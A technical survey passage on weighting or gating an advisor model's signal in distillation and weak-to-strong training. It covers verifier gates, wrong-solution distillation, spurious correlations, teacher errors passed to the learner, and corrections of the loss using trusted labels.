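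With two advisors, a gate can check whether they agree. Sumit, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Gated Multi-Teacher Distillation for Low-Resource Abstractive Summarization*, did this for Bangla news summaries. They trained on existing reference summaries, so the method is not on-policy, but the gate works token by token in the same way. Let $S_t$ be 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the advisors' probabilities, scaled so that it runs from 0 to 1. The loss at each token is

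$$\lambda_t\,L_{\text{advisors}} + (1-\lambda_t)\,L_{\text{reference}}, \qquad \lambda_t = \sigma\big(5(S_t-0.5)\big)$$

The advisors get a weight of 0.92 when they agree completely and 0.08 when they have nothing in common, and the reference summary gets the rest.

The gate made the summaries worse. Ordinary training on the references scored 0.216 on ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the reference text. Training with two advisors at fixed weights scored 0.210, with the full gate 0.177, and with weights based only on confidence 0.117. The confidence formula keeps each advisor's weight between 27% and 73%, so the weights alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop from the fixed version. Sumit and colleagues suggest that the learner was already close to its advisors' quality and so had little to gain from them.

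*Compatibility Matters* (Wei, Woo and colleagues, 2026) chooses between two advisors at each token, taking either the more confident one or the one closer to the learner. It splits the learner's shortfall from an ideal model into the advisor's shortfall from that ideal and the learner's shortfall from the advisor. Choosing the closer advisor makes imitation easier, but closeness doesn't measure the advisor's quality. On some tasks, the chance of solving a problem within several attempts rose by 10 points or more.

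### Gates that use the learner's results

A verifier can supply the missing information about correctness. In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, the learner attempts each problem several times and the verifier gives each attempt a reward of 1 or 0. In the simplest version, the training signal for each token is its attempt's reward minus the group's average. If one of four attempts succeeds, its tokens each get +0.75 and the tokens in the other attempts each get −0.25. If all four fail, every signal is zero and the learner gains nothing from the problem, so an advisor can add the most in this case.

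Tiwari and colleagues add the advisor's signal only to failed attempts, with weight $(1-p)^\gamma$, where $p$ is the share of attempts in the group that succeeded and $\gamma$ is a constant. With $\gamma = 1$ and two successes in eight attempts, the signal has weight 0.75 on each failed attempt. They also replace $\Delta_t$ with $2\tanh(\Delta_t/2)$, which keeps it between −2 and 2 so that a few extreme tokens can't dominate. For two learners, average accuracy on code was 1.7 and 1.8 points higher than with GRPO alone, and average accuracy on mathematics was within half a point of GRPO's.

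*I-SDPO* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the advisor only when all 16 attempts at a problem fail. The advisor is a running average of the learner's past versions, with the correct solution in its prompt. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the advisor is used with probability $(1-p)^{16}$, which falls as the learner improves, from 18.5% at $p = 0.1$ to 0.3% at $p = 0.3$.

They justify this with a simple model in which the reward and the advisor pull the learner towards different points. If the advisor has a constant weight $\lambda$ relative to the reward, the learner ends up a fraction $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the way from the reward's point to the advisor's. With equal weights, it ends up halfway, however long it trains.

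Average accuracy in four sciences was 56.67% with GRPO, 65.74% with distillation alone, 66.01% when the advisor handled every failed attempt, and 70.31% with the gate on whole problems. In a separate comparison, the gated method scored 68.16% with what appear to be the same settings, mainly because its physics result was lower, so the size of its lead is uncertain.

Both gates measure whether the learner needs help, but not whether the advisor can give it. In *DiffGate*, the advisor has its greatest influence on problems where every attempt by the learner failed, and it may be unable to solve many of those either. *I-SDPO* reduces this risk by showing its advisor the correct solution. *Verify Before You Distill* tests the advisor itself:

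| Gate | Weight on the advisor | Decided for each |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Usual signal, plus forward KL if $H_t > 0.8$ | Token |
| *When and Where to Trust the Teacher* | $\exp(-H_t/\tau)$ | Token |
| Lu, Yao and colleagues | $\sigma(5\Delta_t)$ | Token |
| Sumit and colleagues | $\sigma(5(S_t-0.5))$ | Token |
| Tiwari and colleagues | $(1-p)^\gamma$ if the attempt failed, otherwise 0 | Attempt |
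| *I-SDPO* | 1 if all the learner's attempts failed, otherwise 0 | Prompt |
| *Verify Before You Distill* | 1 if at least 2 of 3 advisor attempts pass, otherwise 0 | Prompt |

### Testing the advisor on each prompt

*Verify Before You Distill* first tested whether the teacher's own confidence could show when to trust its advice. The teacher answered each of 2,400 prompts per subject ten times, and a prompt counted as reliable if at least 70% of the answers passed the verifier. Confidence separated reliable prompts from the rest with an AUROC of 0.73 on mathematics but only 0.51 on code.

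On prompts where fewer than half of the answers passed, the advisor's most confident answer was wrong 84% of the time on code and 61% on mathematics. Choosing the most confident answer is therefore not enough to make the advice reliable. These figures don't show that confidence makes errors more likely, because most answers to these prompts are wrong by definition.

During training, the advisor makes three new attempts at each prompt while the learner writes its own. If at least two of the advisor's attempts pass, the learner trains on that prompt using only the advisor's signal for every token. Otherwise, it uses only GRPO.

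If the advisor solves a prompt with probability $r$, the gate admits it with probability $3r^2(1-r)+r^3$. This is 0.216 when $r=0.3$ and 0.896 when $r=0.8$. Suppose 80 of 100 prompts have $r=0.8$ and the other 20 have $r=0.3$. The gate then admits about 72 of the first group and 4 of the second, so about 6% of the admitted prompts are ones the advisor usually fails. It also rejects about 8 prompts that the advisor usually solves.

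The same calculation helps to explain a test of stricter and looser gates, which used five attempts:

| Passes required | Admitted if the advisor solves 30% | Admitted if it solves 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 0.832 | >0.999 |
| 3 of 5 | 0.163 | 0.942 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.002 | 0.328 |

Requiring three passes out of five worked best on all three mathematics benchmarks, beating ungated distillation by 1.9, 3.3 and 3.7 points. Requiring fewer passes gave smaller gains. Requiring all five lowered the score on one benchmark from 54.3% to 52.0%, probably because that gate rejects most of the prompts a fairly good advisor can solve.

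In the main experiments, the advisors were copies of the learner's starting model that had been further trained with GRPO, one for each subject. Over seven benchmarks in mathematics, code and instruction following, a 4-billion-parameter learner averaged 54.57 with ungated distillation and 56.67 with the gate, and a 35-billion-parameter learner averaged 62.44 and 63.53. The best competing method, which gates tokens by how well the two models agree, reached 56.51 and 62.66. The gate's lead of 0.16 over that method for the smaller learner is too small to mean much, especially as three of the seven benchmarks were run only once. The clearest gain was on a coding benchmark, where the larger learner started at 60.0% and reached 60.2% without the gate and 64.0% with it, above the advisor's own 62.7%.

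Part of the improvement comes from the reinforcement learning that replaces rejected advice. The researchers measured this by also training learners that simply skipped the rejected prompts:

| Training | No gate | Skip rejected prompts | Use GRPO on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4B | 62.20 | 63.52 | 64.67 |
| Mathematics, 35B | 71.60 | 71.67 | 72.27 |
| All three subjects, 4B | 53.40 | 54.97 | 54.54 |
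| All three subjects, 35B | 60.99 | 61.78 | 61.94 |

For the larger learner in mathematics, removing the unreliable advice added 0.07 points, and GRPO produced nearly all of the gain. In the other three rows, skipping the prompts with unreliable advice produced at least half of the gain.

The extra attempts add little training time because the advisor's processors are otherwise mostly idle while the learner generates its outputs. In one timed comparison, each training step took 5.9% longer.

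### Wrong solutions that teach almost as well

*On-Policy Self-Distillation Does Not Require Verified Privileged Information* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, November 2026) casts doubt on how much this checking matters. The same 4-billion-parameter model served as learner and advisor, but the advisor's prompt also contained a solution by a larger expert model. The researchers used the same problems in two conditions, one where all these solutions ended in the right answer and one where all ended in a wrong answer. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the model to reproduce the solutions directly.

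The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Training | Text, right solutions | Text, wrong solutions | Images, right solutions | Images, wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation | +1.95 | +1.95 | +3.69 | +2.98 |
| Direct fine-tuning | −5.65 | +0.56 | +2.06 | +0.93 |

With distillation, wrong solutions worked as well as right ones on text problems and nearly as well on image problems. On image problems that the expert could solve but the original model couldn't, distillation gained 11.8 points with right solutions and 11.1 with wrong ones. Direct fine-tuning on the same problems gained 5.3 points with right solutions and 2.1 with wrong ones, so the errors did matter there. On text problems, fine-tuning on right solutions did more harm than fine-tuning on wrong ones, so the text results don't show this contrast.

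To find out why, Radevski and colleagues compared the directions in which different solutions would push the learner's probabilities. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. On image problems, the similarity was 0.77 between two right solutions, 0.72 between a right and a wrong one, and 0.34 between solutions to two different problems. It was 0.98 between a right solution and a copy with only the final answer changed. The solution mostly affects how the advisor scores the working, and a wrong solution often contains much the same working as a right one.

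Two other features of the experiment made wrong solutions less likely to do harm. First, the expert wrote three solutions to each problem, and the researchers kept only problems with at least one right and one wrong solution, so the wrong ones were probably close to correct. Second, in the analysis of directions, the learner reached the length limit before stating an answer in 69% of its attempts, which left little opportunity for a wrong answer to have an effect.

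### When a gate is worth having

The two findings are compatible if the harm depends on how much of the advice is wrong. Suppose an attempt has 500 tokens and the advisor is wrong only about the last 10. Rejecting the whole prompt removes 490 useful signals to avoid 10 harmful ones. When the answer is a single label, as with the thousand items, there is no working to learn from, so a wrong label makes all of the advice wrong.

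The size of the signals matters as well as their number. If the 490 useful signals have an average size of 0.1 and the 10 harmful ones a size of 5, the totals are 49 and 50, so the harmful tokens have about as much total influence as the useful ones. The bound from *DiffGate* shrinks each harmful signal to about 2 and their total to about 20, while the useful total stays at 49. Limiting extreme signals can therefore remove much of the harm from a wrong final answer without rejecting anything. Radevski and colleagues also capped the loss on individual tokens in their text experiments.

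A gate on whole prompts should matter most when the advisor takes a wrong approach from the start, because then its working is wrong as well as its answer. The November study doesn't cover this case, since it kept only problems that the expert solved once or twice in three attempts. A two-of-three gate on the expert would have rejected the problems it solved only once, even though the learner apparently still learned something from wrong solutions to such problems.

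Whether to reject a teacher's advice also depends on what the learner can use instead. In *Verify Before You Distill*, the smaller learner's attempts included both successes and failures on 79% of rejected mathematics prompts, so GRPO still provided a training signal. If all the attempts fail, GRPO provides no signal, and imperfect advice may be better than none.

### Training without a verifier

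Essays, medical advice and many other kinds of text cannot be checked automatically. People can still mark the advisor's answers to a sample of prompts, which would show whether a signal that takes less work to obtain, such as the advisor's confidence, works for that kind of task. In the tests above, such a sample would have supported using confidence on mathematics but not on code. People could also use the marks to train a gate on the advisor's hidden states, although the chess gate needed thousands of marks to work well.

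If good reference texts exist, the learner can train on them instead when the advice looks doubtful. The Bangla results are a reason to first compare any such gate with ordinary training on the references. For long explanations by an advisor that is usually nearly right, it may be enough to use all the advice and limit extreme signals, but so far the evidence for this comes only from mathematics.

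*Verify Before You Distill* describes GATES, a method that replaces the verifier with agreement among an advisor's sampled solutions, which it treats as a sign of reliability. Like other measures of spread across repeated attempts, agreement does not detect systematic errors. If an advisor gives the same wrong answer to a prompt 80% of the time, the probability that at least two of three attempts give that answer is 0.896, the same as for a right answer given 80% of the time.

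## What happens when the advisor is confidently wrong on a whole class of inputs?

A gate that detects an advisor's systematic errors may still not stop the learner from copying them, because lowering the weight on bad advice often doesn't change the learner's final answer.

Take an input with two possible labels, where the advice is wrong with probability $r$. Let $p$ be the probability that the learner gives the correct label. With a trust weight $w$, the expected cross-entropy loss on the advice is

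$$w\big[-(1-r)\log p - r\log(1-p)\big]$$

Setting the slope to zero gives $(1-r)/p = r/(1-p)$, so the loss is smallest at $p = 1-r$. The weight cancels because it multiplies both terms. Among the thousand items, the advice on kind B is wrong 70% of the time, so the learner ends up giving the correct label a probability of 0.30 on those items, whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. If the advice is always wrong, that probability goes to 0.

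To change this, a gate has to give different weights to different labels on the same kind of input. If right labels get weight $u$ and wrong ones $v$, the minimum moves to

$$p = \frac{(1-r)\,u}{(1-r)\,u + r\,v}$$

On B, this exceeds 0.5 only if $u$ is more than 7/3 times $v$. Gates that use the learner's results on trusted examples can sometimes reach this ratio. But if the advisor is wrong on every input of a certain kind, there are no right labels to favour, so no positive weights will help.

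### When a lower weight helps

A lower weight on the advice is useful if the learner also has another source of correct answers, such as trusted labels. Suppose the learner treats all B items alike, and its loss includes $t$ trusted labels for B as well as the 200 pieces of advice, of which 60 are right and 140 are wrong. If each piece of advice has weight $w$, the correct answer has a total weight of $t + 60w$ and the wrong answer has $140w$, so the learner favors the correct answer if $t > 80w$. This takes more than 80 trusted labels when the advice has full weight ($w = 1$), and more than 8 when $w = 0.1$.

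The learner's prior knowledge can play the same role. If a pretrained learner gives the correct label a probability of 0.8 on B, a mixing gate with weight $\lambda$ on the advice produces an average target of $0.3\lambda + 0.8(1-\lambda)$, which favours the correct label when $\lambda$ is below 0.6.

Without a mixing gate, the same learner would eventually forget what it knew, but a lower weight delays this. Suppose each training step changes the learner's log-odds on B directly, with a step size of 0.1. The probability of the correct label falls from 0.8 to below 0.5 after about 40 steps at full weight, and after about 140 steps at a weight of 0.3. If training stops after 100 steps, the learner is wrong at full weight but still right at 0.3, although both weights would lead to the same result if training continued long enough.

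Limited capacity matters too. If two kinds of input are equally common, and the advice is right 70% of the time on one and 10% on the other, a learner that cannot tell them apart has to give the correct label the same probability on both. With equal weights, that probability is 0.40. Reducing the weight on the second kind to 0.25 raises it to 0.58. This works only if the same rule is right for both kinds. A larger network that can distinguish them will go back to 0.10 on the second.

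### Weak-to-strong training on skewed data

Weak-to-strong training relies on the learner's prior knowledge to make up for bad advice, but the mix of training data affects how well this works. If most cows in a collection of animal photographs stand in pastures and most camels in deserts, a model can label most of the photographs correctly by looking at the background. This spurious correlation fails on the minority of photographs that show a cow in a desert or a camel in a pasture.

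Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (accepted at ICLR 2026), studied two datasets in which the minority can be too small. The minority makes up a share $\eta_\ell$ of the labelled data that trains the advisor and a share $\eta_u$ of the unlabelled data on which the advisor then trains the learner.

Their theory covers linear models on fixed features. Both models can represent the correct answers exactly, so the advisor's errors come from having a limited number of noisy labels. In the simplest case, the learner gets plenty of advice, and its features encode the groups in a way unrelated to the advisor's. The fall in squared error from advisor to learner is then proportional to

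$$k + D\big[(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2 - (\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2\big]$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the minority's share of the test data, $k$ is the number of dimensions in which the advisor's features encode the group, and $D$ measures how far apart the groups are in those features.

The gain is largest when the learner's data have the same mix as the advisor's, even if that mix is skewed. Suppose the test data are balanced and 10% of the advisor's training examples are from the minority class. If the learner's data also have 10%, the gain is $k + 0.16D$, but if they are balanced, it is $k$. If the advisor's data have 40% and the learner's have 10%, the gain is $k - 0.08D$. The learner then does worse than its advisor whenever $D$ is above $12.5k$, no matter how much advice it gets.

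This happens because the learner cannot reproduce the part of the advisor's error that varies between groups. Instead, it learns the average of that part over its own data, and this average is smallest when those data have the same mix of groups as the advisor's training data.

Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern with five pretrained image models, paired as advisors and learners, on four datasets: birds on land or water, faces of different ages and genders, cats and dogs indoors or outdoors, and nine types of object with matching or random backgrounds. When the advisor had trained on balanced data, giving the learner more minority images increased its gain over the advisor in 36 of 40 combinations of dataset and model pair. When the advisor had trained on skewed data, balancing the learner's data reduced the gain in 32 of 40. On the three datasets with a well-defined worst group, the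 gain in that group's accuracy also fell in 22 of 30 combinations. Balancing only the learner's data to protect a minority can therefore make things worse.

### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues then retrained each learner on the examples where its own predictions had the lowest entropy, still using the advisor's labels. They replaced cross-entropy with the generalised cross-entropy loss

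$$\frac{1-p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the learner gives the advised label and $q$ is between 0 and 1. The gradient of this loss is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient times $p^q$, so the loss contains a soft gate. With $q = 0.7$, a label that the learner considers 90% likely gets a weight of 0.93, and one it considers 1% likely gets 0.04.

Retraining improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, model pair and type of skew. The table gives the average improvement over plain weak-to-strong training in relative terms, so a 10% improvement would raise an accuracy of 50% to 55%:

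| Dataset | Advisor balanced, learner skewed: average | Same: worst group | Advisor skewed, learner balanced: average | Same: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 6.32% | 10.12% | 7.72% | 32.15% |
| Faces (BFFHQ) | 5.52% | 4.06% | 3.12% | 3.57% |
| Cats and dogs (BG-COCO) | 10.51% | 11.76% | 4.50% | 3.71% |
| Objects (ImageNet-9) | 12.23% | – | 11.23% | – |

On the bird images, retraining also beat the confidence loss from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* with both types of skew. In all three cases where retraining lowered accuracy, the advisor was skewed and the learner's data was balanced.

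In that setting, the filter helps partly by removing minority examples. The learner's most confident predictions were almost all on majority images, and the advisor's labels for these were nearly always right. Keeping only these images brings the mix of majority and minority images in the learner's data closer to the advisor's again. In tests that left out one component, using all the images instead of only the confident ones lowered worst-group accuracy by 8.58 points on birds, 3.73 on faces and 5.44 on cats and dogs. Switching back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by only 2.39, 1.90 and 1.46 points.

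The minority can benefit from losing its own labels because the same rule applies to both groups. A waterbird is still a waterbird when it stands on land, and the pretrained features let the learner apply what it learns from the majority to the minority. If the minority followed a different rule, as sarcastic reviews may, the same filter would leave the learner with no way to learn that rule.

### Errors transfer more than correct answers

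Without such a filter, the learner may copy an advisor's mistakes more readily than its correct answers. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. The learner usually had the same design and starting parameters as the teacher, which acted as its advisor. They measured how often the two agreed on new inputs, separately for inputs the teacher got right and wrong. They compared this with two controls, one trained without a teacher and the other on uniform probabilities instead of the teacher's.

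On a set of small photographs, the first teacher had fitted its training labels almost perfectly, so its outputs added little to them. Distillation with 90% of the weight on this teacher raised the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by only about 0.2 points. The second teacher, trained on randomly altered photographs, was more accurate on new photographs (63.9% against 60.5%) but fitted its training labels less closely. Distillation from this teacher raised the student's agreement with the teacher's wrong answers by about 12 points, far more than it raised agreement with the right ones.

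Copying the second teacher barely improved accuracy. The learner reached 64.4% at best, compared with 64.0% without a teacher and 65.7% with uniform probabilities. The uniform probabilities contain no knowledge, but they keep the learner from becoming overconfident.

Part of the imbalance may be unavoidable, because an independently trained model already agrees with the teacher on most inputs that the teacher gets right, which leaves little room for agreement to increase there. In several experiments, the learner became hardly any more similar to the teacher than the controls did. But when it copied the teacher substantially, it usually copied the teacher's errors more than its correct answers. Mason-Williams and colleagues also altered a teacher to make one specific error in text, and the learner picked it up.

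The distillation loss can't show that the teacher is wrong on a whole class of inputs. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analysed small networks in which the correct answer depends on a factor that the teacher cannot represent. They proved that making this factor more important increases the learner's error on the real task but does not change its training or how well it imitates the teacher. This is because the learner sees only the teacher's outputs, which the missing factor never affects.

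### Gates trained on another model's labels

Measuring the error on the real task requires correct labels, and labels from a language model can be systematically wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) examined such labels for comments in online conversations and found that they produced an apparent pattern of escalation linked to comments that address someone as "you". The bias appeared on every forum tested, but not in dialogues with chatbots. Overall agreement with human labels did not reveal it. Correcting for the labeller's measured error rates did not remove it either, because those rates measure how many labels are wrong, not which ones.

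If the labelling model accepts the advisor's wrong answers as correct, a gate trained on its labels learns to trust the advisor on those inputs. Testing the gate on more labels from the same model will then make it look better than it is.

Chen and Le (2026), in *Suggested Change Is a Separate Test for Memory-Retirement Gates*, give a formula for the size of this effect. Let $s$ be the share of accept-or-reject decisions that the gate gets wrong, $g$ the share that the labels get wrong, and $b$ the share where both are wrong. The gate's measured error is then

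$$s + g - 2b$$

The gate's measured error is lower than its true error $s$ whenever the gate repeats more than half of the labels' mistakes. A gate that reproduces its labels perfectly has $s = g = b$, so its measured error is zero but its true error is $g$.

The gates decide whether an assistant should delete a stored fact about its user. If the user reports having sold a car, the assistant should delete the fact that the user drives it. A test drive in another car is only a hint, so the assistant should keep the fact. One gate wrongly deleted 3 of 72 facts (4.2%) on hints labelled by a majority of three language models, but 12 of 25 (48.0%) on hints labelled by humans.

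The comparison exaggerates the problem, since most of the 25 hints went to a person because the models had disagreed about them. Some of the human labels also matched an AI's earlier answers on every decision to delete or keep, which raises doubts about whether those human labels were independent. Chen and Le used the model labels to score gates, not to train them. Still, a 4.2% error rate would be misleading if applied to all hints.

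### Why refining the labels may not be enough

A stronger model can rewrite the advisor's labels instead of weighting them. In label refinement, the strong model receives a question and several examples labelled by the advisor, then writes a new answer. The examples convey what the task is, and the strong model uses its own knowledge to answer the question.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) analyses this problem using a theoretical model in which every answer depends on a hidden concept, such as what kind of answer the question calls for. The strong model can answer under each concept but assigns the wrong probabilities to the concepts. The advisor was trained on the right task, but its answers are biased.

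Suppose the task is to rate the food in restaurant reviews, and the strong model can't tell from the advisor's examples whether to rate the food or the service. If it chooses food 80% of the time, a fifth of the refined labels will be ratings of the service. Refining a million reviews instead of a thousand doesn't change that fraction. More examples in each prompt can help, but in their analysis any fixed number generally leaves some chance of choosing the wrong concept.

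Training on a mix of the two sources has the same problem. If one source's estimates are on average 2 too high and the other's are 1 too high, every weighted average of them is on average between 1 and 2 too high. Errors in opposite directions can cancel, but only at one weight, and finding that weight requires some information about the true values.

Somerstep and colleagues prove that under their assumptions neither approach converges on the right answer, even with unlimited data. A third procedure does converge, using deconvolution, which works backwards from a blurred mixture to the parts that produced it. They describe this procedure as idealised and possibly impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, so its main value is to show that the data contain information current methods miss. The negative result does not rule out improvement over the advisor or apply to methods that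 also have correct labels for the task.

### Correcting the loss instead of weighting it

With a few correct labels, a learner can subtract the advisor's errors from the loss:

$$L(f) = L_T(f) + \lambda\big[A_{\text{all}}(f) - A_T(f)\big]$$

$L_T$ is the average loss on the correct labels in the trusted set. $A_{\text{all}}$ is the average loss on the advice over a large set of inputs. $A_T$ is the same average over the trusted inputs, so the advisor has to label those too.

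If the trusted inputs are a random sample from the same population, $A_{\text{all}}$ and $A_T$ have the same expected value for any given learner, however bad the advice is. The bracket is then zero on average, leaving the expected value of $L_T$, which is the learner's true loss. On B, about 70% of the labels in both advice terms are wrong, so these errors cancel on average and the correct labels determine the answer, even if no one knows that kind B exists.

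The cancellation is exact only on average. Suppose the trusted set has 20 items of kind B and $\lambda$ is 1. If the advisor is wrong on 14 of them, exactly 70%, the corrected loss on B is smallest when the learner gives the correct label a probability of 1. If the advisor is wrong on 12, the subtraction is too small and the best probability is 0.90. If it is wrong on 16, the subtraction is too large, the wrong label has a negative total weight, and the learner can lower the loss without limit. Ren and colleagues ruled out negative weights because of this instability.

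The correction can also fail with a flexible network, because the argument for it applies only to a learner chosen independently of the trusted examples. A network that sees the same 20 examples many times can memorise their correct labels and copy the advice on all other B items. The method therefore still depends on the learner generalising from the trusted B items to the rest.

The trusted set must also be representative. If it has no B items, $A_T$ subtracts nothing for B and all the wrong labels stay in the loss.

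### Prediction-powered and doubly robust training

This formula comes from prediction-powered inference, a method for estimating statistics from a few correct labels and many predictions. In *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning*, Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) use it to train models and adjust $\lambda$ after every step. They look for the $\lambda$ that makes the squared gradient smallest. Because the average gradient is the same for every $\lambda$, this value also gives the least variance. With $\lambda = 0$, the learner uses only the trusted labels.

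*Doubly Robust Self-Training* (2023) uses a closely related method. The loss starts from the advice on all inputs, including the trusted ones, and replaces the advice with the correct label wherever there is one. Ordinary self-training does this too, but it gives each replacement the same weight as any other example, which is 1/10,100 with 10,000 advised inputs and 100 trusted ones. The doubly robust loss gives each replacement a weight of 1/100, so that the 100 replacements represent the errors in the whole dataset. In the formula above, this corresponds to $\lambda = 10{,}000/10{,}100$ if $A_{\text{all}}$ covers only the inputs without trusted labels. Under certain conditions, the true parameters are a local minimum of this loss but not of the ordinary one.

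Shoham and colleagues tested their method with advisors that were bad at one group. In an artificial regression task, the advisor was perfect on 80% of examples, but the true values of the other 20% were shifted by up to 7, which its advice did not account for. The learner had 20 examples with trusted labels and 1,000 with advice. Simply adding the loss on the advice to the loss on the trusted labels worked worse for the smaller group than using the trusted labels alone. Their corrected loss tended to give the lowest error for that group, especially when the shift was large.

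They then trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs, with about 700 trusted images and 16,500 advised ones. The advisor had been trained on about 800 people over 30 but, in the most skewed version, only 10 younger people. Uncorrected advice again did worse than no advice, and corrected advice did better. On an image task with corrupted pictures of dogs, cats and deer, training with the corrected loss also gave the highest accuracy, both overall and on the corrupted pictures. On house prices, adjusting $\lambda$ during training worked about as well as choosing it beforehand.

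The method assumes that the trusted and advised examples come from the same source, as they did in these experiments. Shoham and colleagues describe this assumption as a key limitation, since unlabelled data often come from somewhere else.

### The cost for small groups

The correction removes bias by relying on a small sample, which adds variance. The simplest case is estimating the share of items with a certain label, with $\lambda$ set to 1. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the variance of the corrected estimate, which in simplified notation is

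$$\frac{a(1-a)}{N} + \frac{e-\Delta^2}{m}$$

where $a$ is the share that the advisor reports, $N$ the number of advised items, $e$ the advisor's error rate, $\Delta$ the difference between the reported and true shares, and $m$ the number of trusted items. Getting more advice shrinks only the first term.

For other values of $\lambda$, the second term depends on how well the advice tracks the truth. Assume that both labels are equally common within each kind and that the advisor errs equally often on both. The table gives the second term multiplied by $m$, the number of trusted items of that kind:

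| $\lambda$ | Kind A (95% right) | Kind B (30% right) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (trusted labels only) | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| 0.64 (best single value for both kinds together) | 0.064 | 0.480 |
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.700 |
| Best between 0 and 1 for each kind | 0.048 (at 0.90) | 0.250 (at 0) |

Using $\lambda = 0.64$ for both A and B cuts the variance on A by about three-quarters but nearly doubles it on B. With 20 trusted B items, the typical error in the estimated share is 11 percentage points with trusted labels alone, 15 at $\lambda = 0.64$, and 19 at $\lambda = 1$. The estimate for B is unbiased in every case, but the errors average out only over many trusted sets, which doesn't help much if you have just one.

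The obvious remedy is to set $\lambda$ separately for each group. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) computes it for each survey question as the covariance between the human and model answers divided by the variance of the model's answers, limited to between 0 and 1. Without that limit, the best value for B would be −0.4, which uses the advice in reverse and lowers 0.250 to 0.210. *Context-Aware Doubly-Robust Semi-Supervised Learning* (2025) likewise criticises existing corrections for ignoring each example's context. But setting $\lambda$ by group requires knowing the groups and having enough trusted examples in each to estimate it.

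### Accepting some bias

More advice can't reduce the variance from the trusted set below a certain level. *ABC-Align* (Frankel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives this limit for training as $S/n$, where $n$ is the number of trusted examples in each step and $S$ is the variation in their gradients that the advice cannot predict. Its method goes below the limit by accepting some of the advisor's bias.

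It gives the correct labels a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, which leaves a fraction $1-\alpha$ of the bias in the gradient. If $B$ is the size of that bias and advice is unlimited, the total squared error is smallest at

$$\alpha = \frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

Suppose $S/n$ is 0.01. With a bias of 1, $\alpha$ is 0.99 and the method removes almost all of the bias. With a bias of 0.1, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the squared error is half that of the best unbiased method. With a bias of 0.01, $\alpha$ is about 0.01, and the learner follows the advice almost completely.

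Frankel and colleagues applied this to training language models, including a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, on human preferences and mathematics problems. They report that it works better than earlier corrections when human labels are scarce.

The approach suits an advisor that is slightly wrong everywhere better than one that is very wrong on a small group of inputs, because $B$ measures the bias of the average gradient. Suppose the advice for 1% of inputs shifts the gradient by 5 and the rest of the advice is unbiased. The average bias is 0.05, so $\alpha$ is 0.2 and 80% of the bias remains. This choice minimizes the average squared error, but all of the remaining bias falls on the small group.

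### Buying trusted labels where the advisor fails

Someone who can still choose which labels to buy can reduce the variance directly. If the goal is the most precise overall average, the standard rule from survey sampling is to allocate labels to each kind in proportion to its size times its remaining standard deviation. When each kind uses its own best $\lambda$, these products are 800 × 0.218 = 174 and, for B, 200 × 0.5 = 100. B should then get about 36 of 100 trusted labels, instead of the 20 expected in a random sample. This reduces the typical error for B from 11 points to 8.

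*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (2026) goes further by giving every item its own probability of getting a trusted label. It divides each correction by that probability to keep the estimate unbiased, so if an item with a 10% chance gets a label, its correction counts ten times. When comparing two groups, it uses a separate labelling policy and a separate $\lambda$ for each.

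Targeting helps only if the advisor's error rate varies between groups. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tested for this variation on three datasets of subjective judgements, grouping the human annotators by demographics. The language model disagreed with 25% to 39% of individual labels on one dataset, 23% to 39% on another and 15% to 23% on the third. None of the 21 comparisons found a significant difference between groups after correction for multiple tests. If the error rate doesn't vary, a model trained to predict the errors can fit only noise. The labels it selects are no more useful than random ones, and selecting them with unequal probabilities adds variance.

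Existing knowledge of the task can suggest which kinds of input the advisor may get wrong. *"You" Is Not Toxic* recommends checking a language model on a sample split by the pattern under study, such as comments that address someone as "you" and comments that don't. The model can help choose which comments people label, but the final estimate should come from the human labels.

The advisor's own uncertainty is a poor guide to which labels need checking, because it is low on inputs where the advisor is confidently wrong. Suppose a policy based on uncertainty gives each of 200 such items a 1% chance of a trusted label. On average the group receives two trusted labels, and 13% of the time it receives none. Each trusted label has a weight of 100 in the correction, so the estimate for that group can change greatly from one draw to the next. Giving every item a reasonable minimum chance uses some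 trusted labels on inputs where the advisor is right, but makes an unsuspected group like B much more likely to appear in the trusted set.

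## Does learned weighting beat simpler uses of the same correct labels?

Instead of fitting a gate, someone with a trusted set of 500 correct labels could train the learner on them directly, or use them to estimate one table of the advisor's errors, choose a single confidence cutoff for the advice, or correct the loss. Fitting a gate is worthwhile only if it beats the best of these options with the same 500 labels. Beating a learner trained on the advice alone isn't enough, because that learner gets no correct labels.

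The simpler options also require estimating fewer numbers. A cutoff is one number. An error table for $K$ classes has $K(K-1)$ free numbers, which is 2 for two classes and 90 for ten. A neural network gate can have many thousands.

### Training on the correct labels

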